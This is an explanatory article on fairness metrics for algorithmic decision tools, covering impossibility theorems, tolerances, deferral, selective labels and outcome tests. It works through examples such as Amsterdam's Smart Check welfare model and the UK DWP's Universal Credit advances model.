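Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Impossibility* that a high average score does not guarantee a useful tool. A tool might flag one person correctly and one wrongly, clear one person correctly and miss a thousand. After calibration, the people with the property would have an average score above 0.99, because nearly all of them are in the unflagged group, where almost everyone has it. Yet half the tool's flags would be wrong, and it would miss nearly everyone with the property.

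Gultchin and colleagues therefore proved a version for yes-or-no predictions, assuming that neither the base rates nor the shares flagged are close to 0% or 100%. If the base rates clearly differ, a tool can come close to equal predictive values and equal error rates only if its PPV, NPV, TPR and specificity are all close to 100%, or all close to 0%, which would mean it is nearly always wrong. The theorem gives no number for "close", so it can't be used to determine whether a five-point tolerance is feasible for a particular system.

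### What a five-point tolerance allows

A tool can bring groups A and B within five points of each other on three of the four rates without being especially accurate. Tool 4 flags 300 of the 500 people with the property in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. It wrongly flags 40 people in A and 24 in B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FNR** | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| **FPR** | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
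| **PPV** | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| **NPV** | 70% | 91% | 21 points |

An auditor who checked only the first three rows would approve it, even though people without the property are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in A as in B, and people who aren't flagged are much more likely to have the property in A. Bringing the NPV within five points as well is much harder, because a useful tool would have to miss fewer than about one in ten of the people in A who have the property.

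In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that are like Tool 4's. They rounded every rate to a whole percentage point, excluded exceptional cases such as a PPV of 100%, and searched for combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%.

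These combinations are arithmetically possible, but the data about real people may not be good enough to reach any of them. Bell and colleagues also did not require equal NPVs.

### A search in real data

Their experiment used five datasets, covering Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and an American census survey. From these they took 16 outcomes to predict, and combined them with attributes such as sex, race and place of residence to get 32 cases.

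In each case a solver looked for a list of people to flag on which FPR, FNR and PPV were all nearly equal across groups. Bell and colleagues switched here from differences to ratios, because a tool with FPRs of 0.2% and 4% would pass under a five-point tolerance. Each group's rate had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. To imitate an imperfect tool, they capped the overall PPV at 70%, and they accepted a list only if meeting the fairness limits did not lower the PPV further.

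The solver succeeded for at least some list sizes in 29 of the 32 cases. The table shows six of these cases, with the highest and lowest base rates among the groups compared.

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Ratio of base odds | Share of people flagged in successful lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, by sex | 24% and 21% | 1.2 | any |
| Maths exam, rural and urban | 40% and 28% | 1.7 | 5% to 90% |
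| Travel time, by race | 69% and 49% | 2.4 | 5% to 55% |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 11% and 4% | 2.7 | none |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | 3.9 | none |
| Diabetes, by sex | 90% and 45% | 11 | 5% to 10% |

Bell and colleagues note that the search failed for the German exam but succeeded for travel time, even though the gap in base rates is slightly larger for travel time. They attribute this to the travel-time base rates being closer to 50%. This matters because the gaps in PPV, FPR and TPR must together account for the whole ratio of the two groups' base odds, which is 3.9 for the German exam and only 2.4 for travel time.

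The diabetes case succeeded, despite that reasoning, because of how the test treats false negatives. A list of only 5% of the patients must miss most of those with diabetes in both sexes, so both FNRs are close to 100% and their ratio is always close to 1. Suppose the list had a PPV of 70% and the same FPR for women and men. It would include 1% of the women with diabetes and 11% of the men with diabetes. The FNRs, 99% and 89%, would easily pass the test, although a man with diabetes would be eleven times as likely to be listed as a woman with diabetes. The tolerances on PPV and FPR can narrow that difference but cannot eliminate it.

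This weakens one of the paper's practical conclusions, that short lists make fairness easier. Bell and colleagues correctly argue that with a well-calibrated score, a shorter list has a higher PPV, which leaves more room for near-equal error rates. But part of the advantage in their experiment comes from comparing miss rates when nearly everyone is missed. If the flag brings help, as it would for a diabetes patient, the ratio of TPRs is more relevant.

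A more basic limitation is that the solver used everyone's true outcomes to choose the lists. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable list exists, a model that selects it must also exist, since a model could memorise who is on the list. But a real tool has to predict outcomes from people's records, so it cannot ensure that its errors fall evenly. The experiment shows that base rates and list sizes allow near-equality, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that achieves it.

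They also tried groups defined by race and sex together. Splitting groups further cannot narrow the largest gap in base rates, so they expected fewer solutions. For income, the largest gap rose from 20 points by race to 30 by race and sex, and the longest successful list shrank from 50% of people to 35%. For travel time, the gap also widened, but the longest successful list grew from 55% to 80%, so the list sizes in these results are only a rough guide.

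### Methods that do not see the answers

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) tested a method on people whose outcomes it had not used. The method sorts a trained model's scores into 50 bins, then calculates what share of each group in each bin to move to each nearby bin. It aims to move scores as little as possible while keeping the groups similar in three respects: how many people are in each bin, what share of the people with the property and of those without it are in each bin, and what share of the people in each bin have the property.

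They fitted the method on part of the data, aiming to halve each gap, and measured the results on the rest. The next table gives results for three of six tasks from the American census survey, averaged over 20 trials. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

| Task | AUC | Largest error-rate gap in any bin | Largest predictive gap in any bin |
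|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 0.718 → 0.718 | 0.068 → 0.058 | 0.373 → 0.205 |
| Income | 0.891 → 0.890 | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.199 → 0.151 |
| Public health coverage | 0.793 → 0.792 | 0.040 → 0.024 | 0.159 → 0.144 |

Both kinds of gap shrank in all six tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than Bell and colleagues' search, because the method was tested on new people. But the predictive gaps fell by only 9% to 45%, and in the worst bin they remained between 12 and 21 percentage points. In a separate comparison with the method of Pleiss and colleagues, the new method reduced the error-rate gap but slightly increased the predictive gap, from 0.147 to 0.155.

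The error-rate gaps are also less impressive than they look. Each group's members with the property are spread over 50 bins, so an average bin holds 2% of them. A gap of 0.02 in one bin is therefore as large as the average share. If the gaps in many bins are in the same direction, they add up to a large difference in FNR at a cut-off. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions differ from those in the impossibility theorems and involve less strict trade-offs. Their results show that an untuned model may be unfair by both standards for no good reason, and that some of that unfairness can be removed with almost no downside.

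Gultchin and colleagues build the compromise into training instead. Their method penalises a model for its worst gap in predictive values or its worst gap in error rates, whichever is larger, so shrinking the smaller gap at the expense of the larger one does not reduce the penalty. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on four datasets, including COMPAS.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that developers should keep several conflicting measures and decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, because each measure expresses values that some people hold. They cite Bell and colleagues' experiment in support, but say it used 18 datasets when it used five. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted the cut-offs of trained models in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. The adjustment reduced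 the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' flagging rates had been more than 20 percentage points apart, but worsened it in 3 of 4 where they had been less than 5 points apart. This suggests that trying to shrink a small gap can make it worse, though four cases are very few. Narla measured flagging rates and error rates but not PPV, so the study does not test the conflict itself.

Bell and colleagues advise organisations to set the tolerance in consultation with the people affected, before looking at the results. Otherwise an organisation can choose a tolerance its system already meets.

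### Leaving some people undecided

A system that may defer some decisions can exactly equalize PPV, NPV, FPR and FNR across groups among the people it does classify. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) describes a family of methods that do this. The impossibility theorem still applies to those people, so unless the tool classifies them perfectly, deferral has to work by making the groups' base rates equal among them.

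Tool 2, for example, already has a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 95% in both groups. If it defers a random selection of the people with a given label, the label stays as reliable for the rest, so the predictive values do not change. But the share of flagged people changes, and so does the base rate among the people decided. If the tool defers 400 of the 600 flagged people in A and 400 of the 800 unflagged people in B, both groups end up with the same table.

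| Decided people, in each group | Has the property | Lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 40 |
| **Unflagged** | 20 | 380 |

All four rates now match, with an FPR of 9.5% and an FNR of 11%. Tool 2 could also defer people in only one group. The 2018 paper tried all three arrangements on African-American and Caucasian defendants, deferring decisions only for one group, only for the other, or for an equal share of each. In the running example they have these results:

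| Who waits | Deferred in A | Deferred in B | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group A | 500 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Only group B | 0 | 667 | 24% | 4% |
| Equal shares | 400 | 400 | 9.5% | 11% |

Dividing deferrals equally between the groups means deferring 800 people, compared with 500 if only people in group A are deferred. How the deferrals are divided also determines the error rates for everyone else.

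*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* finds that deferring some clearer cases, not just borderline ones, seems unavoidable if a system is to equalize all four rates and keep deferrals low. In the example, to lower the base rate among the decided people in A, Tool 2 has to remove people who probably have the property, and to raise it in B, it has to remove people who probably don't.

Somebody still has to decide about the deferred people, and the conflict is more severe among them because their base rates are much further apart. When equal shares of both groups are deferred, 320 of the 400 deferred people in A have the property, but only 20 of the 400 in B do. Those base rates are 80% and 5%, compared with 50% and 20% in the full groups. Suppose a human reviewer judges the deferred people with the error rates of Tool 1, an FPR and an FNR of 20%. The two stages combined then have a PPV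 of 88% in A and 60% in B, and an FPR of 11% in A and 14.5% in B.

Deferral is an improvement if waiting brings better information, such as a second medical test, because the whole process then makes fewer mistakes. If it only passes the case to someone who is no more accurate, the equal rates cover only the easier cases, which were decided without deferral. Waiting can also be harmful. A delayed loan is an inconvenience, but a defendant may spend the delay in jail. An auditor should therefore ask for the rates for everyone after the final decisions, and for the share of each group that had to wait.

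### Changing the base rates

In Penn and Patty's method, an institution adjusts rewards and penalties to equalize compliance. How much it must adjust them depends on how burdensome compliance is for people. In their model a positive decision is favorable, such as passing a tax check, so the TPR is the share of compliant people who pass and the FPR is the share of non-compliant people who pass.

Complying costs each person some amount c, in money, time or trouble. Let r be the stakes, meaning how much better it is to pass than to fail. Complying raises the chance of passing from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if

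c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs fall below that limit, so an institution that can change r can change the base rate.

It has to equalize the error rates first. Suppose a tax agency's cut-off passes 80% of compliant people and 20% of non-compliant people in group C. The agency has worse information about group D, where its cut-off passes 70% and 40%. It can match D's rates in C by randomizing some decisions. If it passes 80% of the people above C's cut-off and 30% of those below it, then 70% of compliant people and 40% of non-compliant people pass. The agency achieves this equality by making less use of its better information about C, and it now passes twice as many of C's non-compliant people. Penn and Patty's general construction goes further and sets the FPR at 50% in every group. They chose that rate to simplify the proof and do not recommend it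 as a policy.

The agency then adjusts the stakes. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in one group and 1 in the other. If nothing is at stake, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply, because these people have negative costs, meaning that they prefer to comply anyway. To equalize compliance, the highest cost at which people comply must be 1 higher in the second group. If these groups are C and D, TPR − FPR is 0.3, so the stakes must be 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 higher in D. If a unit of cost is $100, passing the check must be worth $333 more to someone in D than to someone in C. If the check were more informative, with a TPR − FPR of 0.6, the difference would be $167.

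All four rates then match, but the agency has broken Penn and Patty's equal stakes condition, which requires the same decision to have the same consequences in every group. They add another condition, aligned incentives, which rules out any system that makes a group comply less than it would if nothing were at stake.

The distribution of costs in the two groups determines whether all these conditions can hold together. If costs are higher throughout one group, as in the example above, the same stakes always produce less compliance in that group, so equal stakes are impossible. Otherwise, there is a cost level with the same share of each group below it, and the institution can set the stakes to reach that level. Aligned incentives also hold if the level is zero or higher.

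Two more of their examples show the difference. In both, costs in one group average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and costs in the other have a standard deviation of 1.

| Average cost in the other group | Compliance with nothing at stake | Cost level where the shares match | Compliance with equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 16% | 2 | 84% in both groups |
| −1 | 50% and 84% | −2 | 16% in both groups |

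In the first case, every condition holds and both groups comply more. In the second, the institution can equalize the groups only by making it worse to pass than to fail. This would satisfy the fairness criteria but reduce compliance to 16%, which no tax agency would want.

Penn and Patty stress that the favourable case survives small changes in the groups' costs, because a nearby level of stakes would still make the compliance rates equal. The stakes must still be set precisely. If they were a quarter too low in the favourable case, 77% of one group and 69% of the other would comply. With the error rates of groups C and D, the PPVs would then be 86% and 80%. To get closer to equal PPVs, an institution would have to know how costs are distributed in each group, and people would have to know their chances of passing well enough to respond as the model assumes.

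An institution could also lower the cost of complying where it is high, for example by simplifying forms or offering free help in another language. In the example that required unequal stakes, lowering every cost in the second group by 1 would make the two groups identical, so the same fine would produce the same compliance in both. Penn and Patty regard this as harder than changing fines or benefits, because institutions often cannot observe or alter people's costs. But lowering costs would not require the agency to punish two people differently for the same finding.

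## What can be checked when true outcomes are known for only some people?

The tables for Tools 1 to 4 are based on knowing who really has the property, but an organisation that runs such a tool usually doesn't know this. It knows at once whom it flagged, but learns the true outcome later, and often only for the claimants it investigated, the patients it tested further or the applicants it lent money to. Researchers call such partial records selective labels.

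### Which outcomes does each measure need?

| Measure | Whose true outcomes it needs |
|---|---|
| Share flagged | nobody's |
| PPV | flagged people's |
| NPV | unflagged people's |
| FPR and FNR | both |

A benefits office that investigates only flagged claims can compare PPVs between groups, but not error rates. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives this as a reason to study predictive parity. Similarly, a lender can count repayments among the people who got loans, but it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, so it can't calculate what share of creditworthy applicants it turned away.

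Predictive parity requires true outcomes. If the office never investigates its flagged claims, it has no PPV to compare. The practical advantage of predictive values applies only to PPV, because equal NPV, the other half of the standard, requires outcomes for the people the office did not flag. The only measure in the table that needs no outcomes is the share flagged, which demographic parity compares. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted demographic parity.

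A high PPV is no evidence that a system misses few cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an AI model that labelled postings and was right about 95% of the time when it applied the label. But for every posting it labelled wrongly, it missed about 22 that should have had the label. An estimate based on the labels was nearly 40% too low, mostly because of the misses.

### Investigating only flagged people

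Tool 3 had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 90% in both groups. Suppose an office investigates everyone the tool flags and nobody else. It would have these records:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, has the property** | 480 | 120 |
| **Flagged, lacks the property** | 320 | 80 |
| **Unflagged, outcome unknown** | 200 | 800 |

The office can confirm that the PPV is 60% in both groups. But the 800 unflagged people in group B could include anywhere from 0 to 800 people with the property. If that number is h, then in group B

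TPR = 120 / (120 + h)

FPR = 80 / (80 + 800 − h).

Setting h to 0 and then to 800 gives the limits for group B, and the same calculation with 200 unflagged people gives the limits for group A.

| | A: possible range | A: actual | B: possible range | B: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TPR** | 71% to 100% | 96% | 13% to 100% | 60% |
| **FPR** | 62% to 100% | 64% | 9% to 100% | 10% |

Each missed case lowers the true positive rate and raises the false positive rate. An office that treats every unflagged person as honest will therefore report the highest possible true positive rate and the lowest possible false positive rate.

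The ranges overlap, so the records alone don't prove that the error rates differ. But suppose unflagged people are no more likely than flagged people to have the property, which is true of any tool that does no worse than flagging people at random. Then at most 60% of the unflagged people have it, or 120 in A and 480 in B. The FPR must now be between 62% and 80% in A and between 9% and 20% in B, so an auditor can conclude that the FPRs differ without investigating any unflagged people. The TPR could still be anywhere from 80% to 100% in A and from 20% to 100% in B.

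### Random checks of unflagged people

The office can narrow the ranges by investigating some unflagged people at random. If it checks n people and a share q of them have the property, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

Suppose the programme is much larger than in the table but has the same proportions, and 10% of the unflagged people checked in group B have the property.

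| Unflagged people checked in B | False omission rate | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 9% to 100% | 13% to 100% |
| 100 | 4% to 16% | 9.4% to 10.6% | 49% to 78% |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 9.7% to 10.3% | 54% to 68% |
| 1,600 | 8.5% to 11.5% | 9.9% to 10.1% | 57% to 64% |

A hundred checks nearly determine the FPR, because its denominator is the number of people without the property, which barely changes if there are a few more or fewer missed cases. The TPR takes many more checks to estimate, because its denominator includes the missed cases, which are scattered through a large pool.

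In group A, where only a fifth of people are unflagged, 100 checks with the same result would put the TPR between 94% and 98% and the FPR between 63% and 66%. Neither range overlaps with B's. So 100 random checks in each group would be enough to show that both error rates differ, but not to measure the TPR gap precisely. Further checks would be most useful in group B, which has more unflagged people and more uncertainty.

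Turning the formula round gives the number of checks needed for a margin e:

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / e².

Measuring a false omission rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 checks. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 6,100 checks, which would find only about 61 missed cases. In one test in *Who Is the Regression About?*, a pilot of 400 records found four misses, too few to decide whether to check next for missed cases or false positives.

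An office can investigate all the doubtful unflagged cases and only a random sample of the rest, as long as it knows each person's chance of selection. An investigated person who had a one in ten chance counts as ten people in the estimate.

### Lending and bail

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. If repayment is the positive outcome, the lender can measure the PPV, the share of borrowers who repay, but not the NPV, FPR or FNR.

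Many credit scores predict default, and lenders decline the applicants these scores flag. A lender can't observe whether those applicants would have defaulted, so it can measure the NPV but not the PPV. Similarly, if judges detain everyone a tool flags, nobody can observe whether those defendants would have committed an offence on release. Predictive parity is therefore easy to check only where the organisation learns the outcomes of the people it flags.

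Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that an auditor who compares groups' true positive rates using only approved applicants, the only people whose outcomes are known, will always find a gap of zero. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the share of creditworthy people who got one is 100% in each group. A lender would therefore pass the audit even if it had turned away most of the creditworthy applicants in one group.

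Random checks are also more expensive in lending. A fraud office only has to spend a caseworker's time to check an unflagged claim, but a lender has to make a loan it expects to go bad, and a court would have to release someone it considers dangerous. Even approving a loan doesn't always reveal whether the applicant would repay it, because some applicants turn down the terms.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

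Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. Doctors biopsy all 170 patients who test positive and a random tenth of the 830 who test negative.

| | Has the disease | Lacks the disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive, all verified** | 80 | 90 |
| **Negative, a tenth verified** | 2 | 81 |

The predictive values are correct in this sample, with a PPV of 47% and an NPV of 98%. But the TPR appears to be 98% (80 of 82) and the FPR 53% (90 of 171), because most of the people who tested negative are missing from both denominators. Counting each verified negative test ten times restores the true rates.

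The correction works because the doctors chose at random among the negatives. If they had chosen patients with worrying symptoms, they might have found 10 cases among the 83. Counting each of those cases ten times would give an estimate of 100 missed cases instead of 20, and a TPR of 44%. The prostate study described earlier may have a similar problem because it included only men who had a biopsy. Its four rates are correct for those men, but they may not hold for men whose doctors saw no reason for a biopsy.

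More elaborate weighting methods assume that, among people with similar records, those with known outcomes are typical of those without. They also need some people of every kind to have known outcomes, so they can't help if an office investigates everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses this approach to estimate the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Without the assumption, the paper's method can sometimes still show that another algorithm would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. But that result measures fairness by the share of people flagged, which can be calculated without knowing any outcomes.

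The assumption is often doubtful, because judges and loan officers notice things that the records leave out. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces it with a limit on how much people with and without known outcomes can differ when their records match. That limit gives a range for the TPR, the FPR or another measure, and the auditor can loosen it until a conclusion no longer holds. For Tool 3, the FPR in B could equal A's only if at least 750 of B's 800 unflagged people (94%) had the property, which is hard to believe when only 60% of flagged people do.

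Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored the unknown outcomes suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much applicants who received loans would have to differ from those who did not for that gap to disappear. The bank must then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

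Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which creates a natural experiment. Lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, but lenient judges release more of them, so more of their outcomes are known. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of one group see misconduct among 10%, 12% and 14% of the people they release. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated base rate of 16% for the group. An auditor who estimated B's base rate this way could work out Tool 3's error rates without checking unflagged people. If the base rate is 20%, 200 people in B have the property, and the tool flagged 120 of them, so it missed 40%.

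*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used New York City bail cases and found that an algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference explained 77% of the racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), by the same authors, used the same kind of evidence to build algorithms that removed this difference and predicted misconduct more accurately. These estimates depend on extrapolating the pattern among real judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

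Another option is to predict the missing outcomes and treat the predictions as true outcomes. This can create a false gap between groups even if the predictions are equally wrong for both. Suppose a lender declines 20% of group A and 60% of group B, and its model overestimates repayment among declined applicants by 10 percentage points in each group. The estimated share of creditworthy people is then too high by 2 points in A (20% of 10) and 6 points in B (60% of 10). If B's true share were 4 points lower than A's, the groups would look equal. Valdrighi and colleagues derived the general formula for this error and designed a lending algorithm that limits it by approving some applicants partly to learn from their outcomes. In simulations based on real data, the algorithm was about as fair as one given every outcome.

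*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses experts' decisions in place of outcomes in cases where the experts would consistently agree. One application is a child-welfare hotline, where agencies learn what happened only in the cases they took up. The approach did well in most simulations, but experts can also agree because they share a bias, and their decisions would then repeat it.

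### When recorded outcomes mislead

Random checks can't correct outcomes that are recorded wrongly. An investigator who knows that a computer flagged a claim may look harder for a problem or settle doubtful cases against the claimant, and the PPV then partly measures the investigator's trust in the computer. Hiding the flag and mixing flagged cases with unflagged ones both help reduce this bias.

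Investigators may also detect the property more easily in one group. Suppose 60% of flagged people in both groups committed fraud, but investigators find 90% of the fraud in group A and only 60% in group B, perhaps because people in B are paid in cash. The recorded PPVs would be 54% and 36%. If the same investigators checked a random sample of unflagged people, they would miss the same share of each group's fraud. COMPAS's rearrest data also have this weakness.

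Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose 60% of flagged patients in groups A and B would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents half of these cases in A and a quarter in B. The recorded PPVs will be 30% in A and 45% in B, so the flag will look less reliable for the group that got better care. A randomised trial could separate the prediction from the effect of acting on it, but *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations often can't repeat a trial each time they update a model.

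Small groups add ordinary statistical noise. With 40 flagged people and a PPV of 60%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so an auditor could easily find a large gap where none exists or miss a real one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave its documents and aggregate results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that published its analysis in 2025. The model used 15 pieces of information, none explicitly about gender or race, and flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56.

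The city trained the first version on past investigations. In those data it had these rates:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | 35% | 53% |
| **PPV** | 60% | 67% |
| **FPR** | 26% | 44% |
| **FNR** | 56% | 41% |

The false negative rates follow from the other published figures. All four rates were available because caseworkers had already investigated everyone in the data. But more than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The false positive rates therefore describe people who had done nothing wrong but whom a caseworker had found suspicious enough to investigate, and the rates could be quite different for other honest applicants. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

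Amsterdam next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This share is practical to measure because it requires outcomes only for flagged people. But it equals the FPR multiplied by the share of the group without the property, so it is close to the FPR only when few people have the property. In the training data, where many people had the property, the wrongly flagged share was 14% for Dutch applicants and 18% for non-Dutch applicants, far below the FPRs of 26% and 44%.

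People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly selected, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, which removed most of the nationality gap but widened the gap in positive predictive value.

In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model mostly led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. The city shelved the model that November.

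The evidence on missed cases is weaker. Lighthouse Reports counted an unflagged application as correctly cleared if caseworkers also saw no need for further investigation, but the caseworkers had only taken a first look at it. Because the model replaced the old screening during the pilot, the city also couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have claimed the main working-age benefit. Staff review every flagged request and a random sample of low-risk ones, without being told the risk score or whether a request was flagged. This is a good defence against biased reviews.

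DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports results for April 2024 to March 2025 as ratios to a comparison group. The department counted a flag as correct if the reviewer refused payment. The last column below is the product of the two published ratios, which gives the number of correct flags per request relative to the comparison group.

| Group (comparison group) | Share flagged | PPV | Correct flags per request |
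|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The model comes close to predictive parity for nationality, since the difference in PPV is small enough to be due to chance. It clearly fails for older claimants and for couples. Flags on couples were about a quarter as likely to be correct as flags on single claimants.

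DWP drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It treats a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, so it approved the results for couples and illness but marked nationality for further work. That test is hard to defend, because the model flagged couples 83% as often as single claimants, even though reviewers confirmed only a fifth as much fraud per request among couples. The lower flagging rate for couples doesn't make up for the large share of false alarms among the couples it flagged.

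The department published no FPRs, but the ratio between the two groups' FPRs can be estimated from the ratios it did publish. Non-UK nationals were flagged 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, with about the same PPV, so they were also wrongly flagged about 2.3 times as often. If fraud is rare in both groups, almost everyone is honest, so the ratio of FPRs must be similar. Judging by the reviewers' decisions, an honest non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national. The IMA (2026), a body that monitors citizens' rights in the UK, received assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. A gap can still arise, because other information in the model can be correlated with nationality.

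DWP could in principle use its random sample of low-risk requests to estimate FNRs by group, but it uses the sample only for an overall figure. Fraud was 2.9 times as common among flagged requests as in the random sample. PPV divided by the base rate always equals TPR divided by the share flagged, so if the sample represents all requests, the model's TPR is 2.9 times the share it flags. The assessment does not report that share, but if it were 5%, for example, the model would catch about 15% of fraudulent requests.

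The department also doesn't know the base rate precisely. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, its most senior official, Schofield (2025), states that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of requests are fraudulent. The letter estimates the year's losses on advances at between £0 and £60 million. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. It could therefore be stopping most of the fraud by value, or only a few per cent of it.

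The group comparisons are also limited. Too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could analyse. Claimants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. Some people may also be recorded in the wrong group, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances.

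In October 2026 a member of parliament asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic for every AI model that refers claims for investigation. In its reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions gave no rates and said it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

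## Does a lower hit rate in one group show discrimination?

Auditors also compare PPVs for a different purpose, to detect discrimination in human decisions. The hit rate of police searches is the PPV of the decision to search. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker suspicion. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. It is popular because it needs little data, but it can suggest discrimination where there is none or miss real discrimination.

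### Becker's reasoning

The economist Gary Becker proposed the test in the 1950s. In his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), he applied it to mortgages. Researchers had been comparing how often banks approved Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit records. Becker thought they should instead compare how profitable the loans were. A discriminating bank accepts some barely profitable white applicants whom it would have rejected had they been Black. Its loans to Black borrowers should therefore earn more on average.

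Comparing approval rates can mislead if the loan officer knew something relevant that the auditor does not. Becker's comparison of loan outcomes avoids much of this problem, because the outcomes show whether the officer's judgement was right, whatever it was based on. For police searches, the expected difference runs in the opposite direction. A search is a burden, unlike a loan, so a group that police search on weaker evidence should have a lower hit rate.

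The reasoning concerns marginal cases, the people an officer only just decided to search. Auditors rarely know who those people are, so they compare each group's average hit rate across all searches. These averages are a good guide to the standard officers apply at the margin only if the people well above that standard are similar in both groups.

### How the average can mislead

Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers from each of groups A and B. Judging by everything an officer can see, the drivers have these chances of carrying contraband:

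| Chance of carrying contraband | Drivers in A | Drivers in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 800 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 0 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 0 |

Officers search every driver with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband. In group A, they find contraband on 20 + 60 = 80 of the 200 drivers they search, a hit rate of 40%. In group B, they find it on 20 + 40 = 60 of 200, a hit rate of 30%. An outcome test would suggest discrimination against B, although the officers used the same threshold for everyone. The gap comes entirely from the riskiest drivers, whom officers would have searched even under a much stricter standard. This problem is called infra-marginality.

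Now suppose officers search drivers in group B only if the chance of finding contraband is at least 40%. They search 100 people and find contraband on 40, so the hit rate is 40% in both groups and the searches satisfy predictive parity. But officers search a driver with a 20% chance of carrying contraband if he belongs to A and let him go if he belongs to B. A police chief who ordered equal hit rates to remove a double standard could create this one instead.

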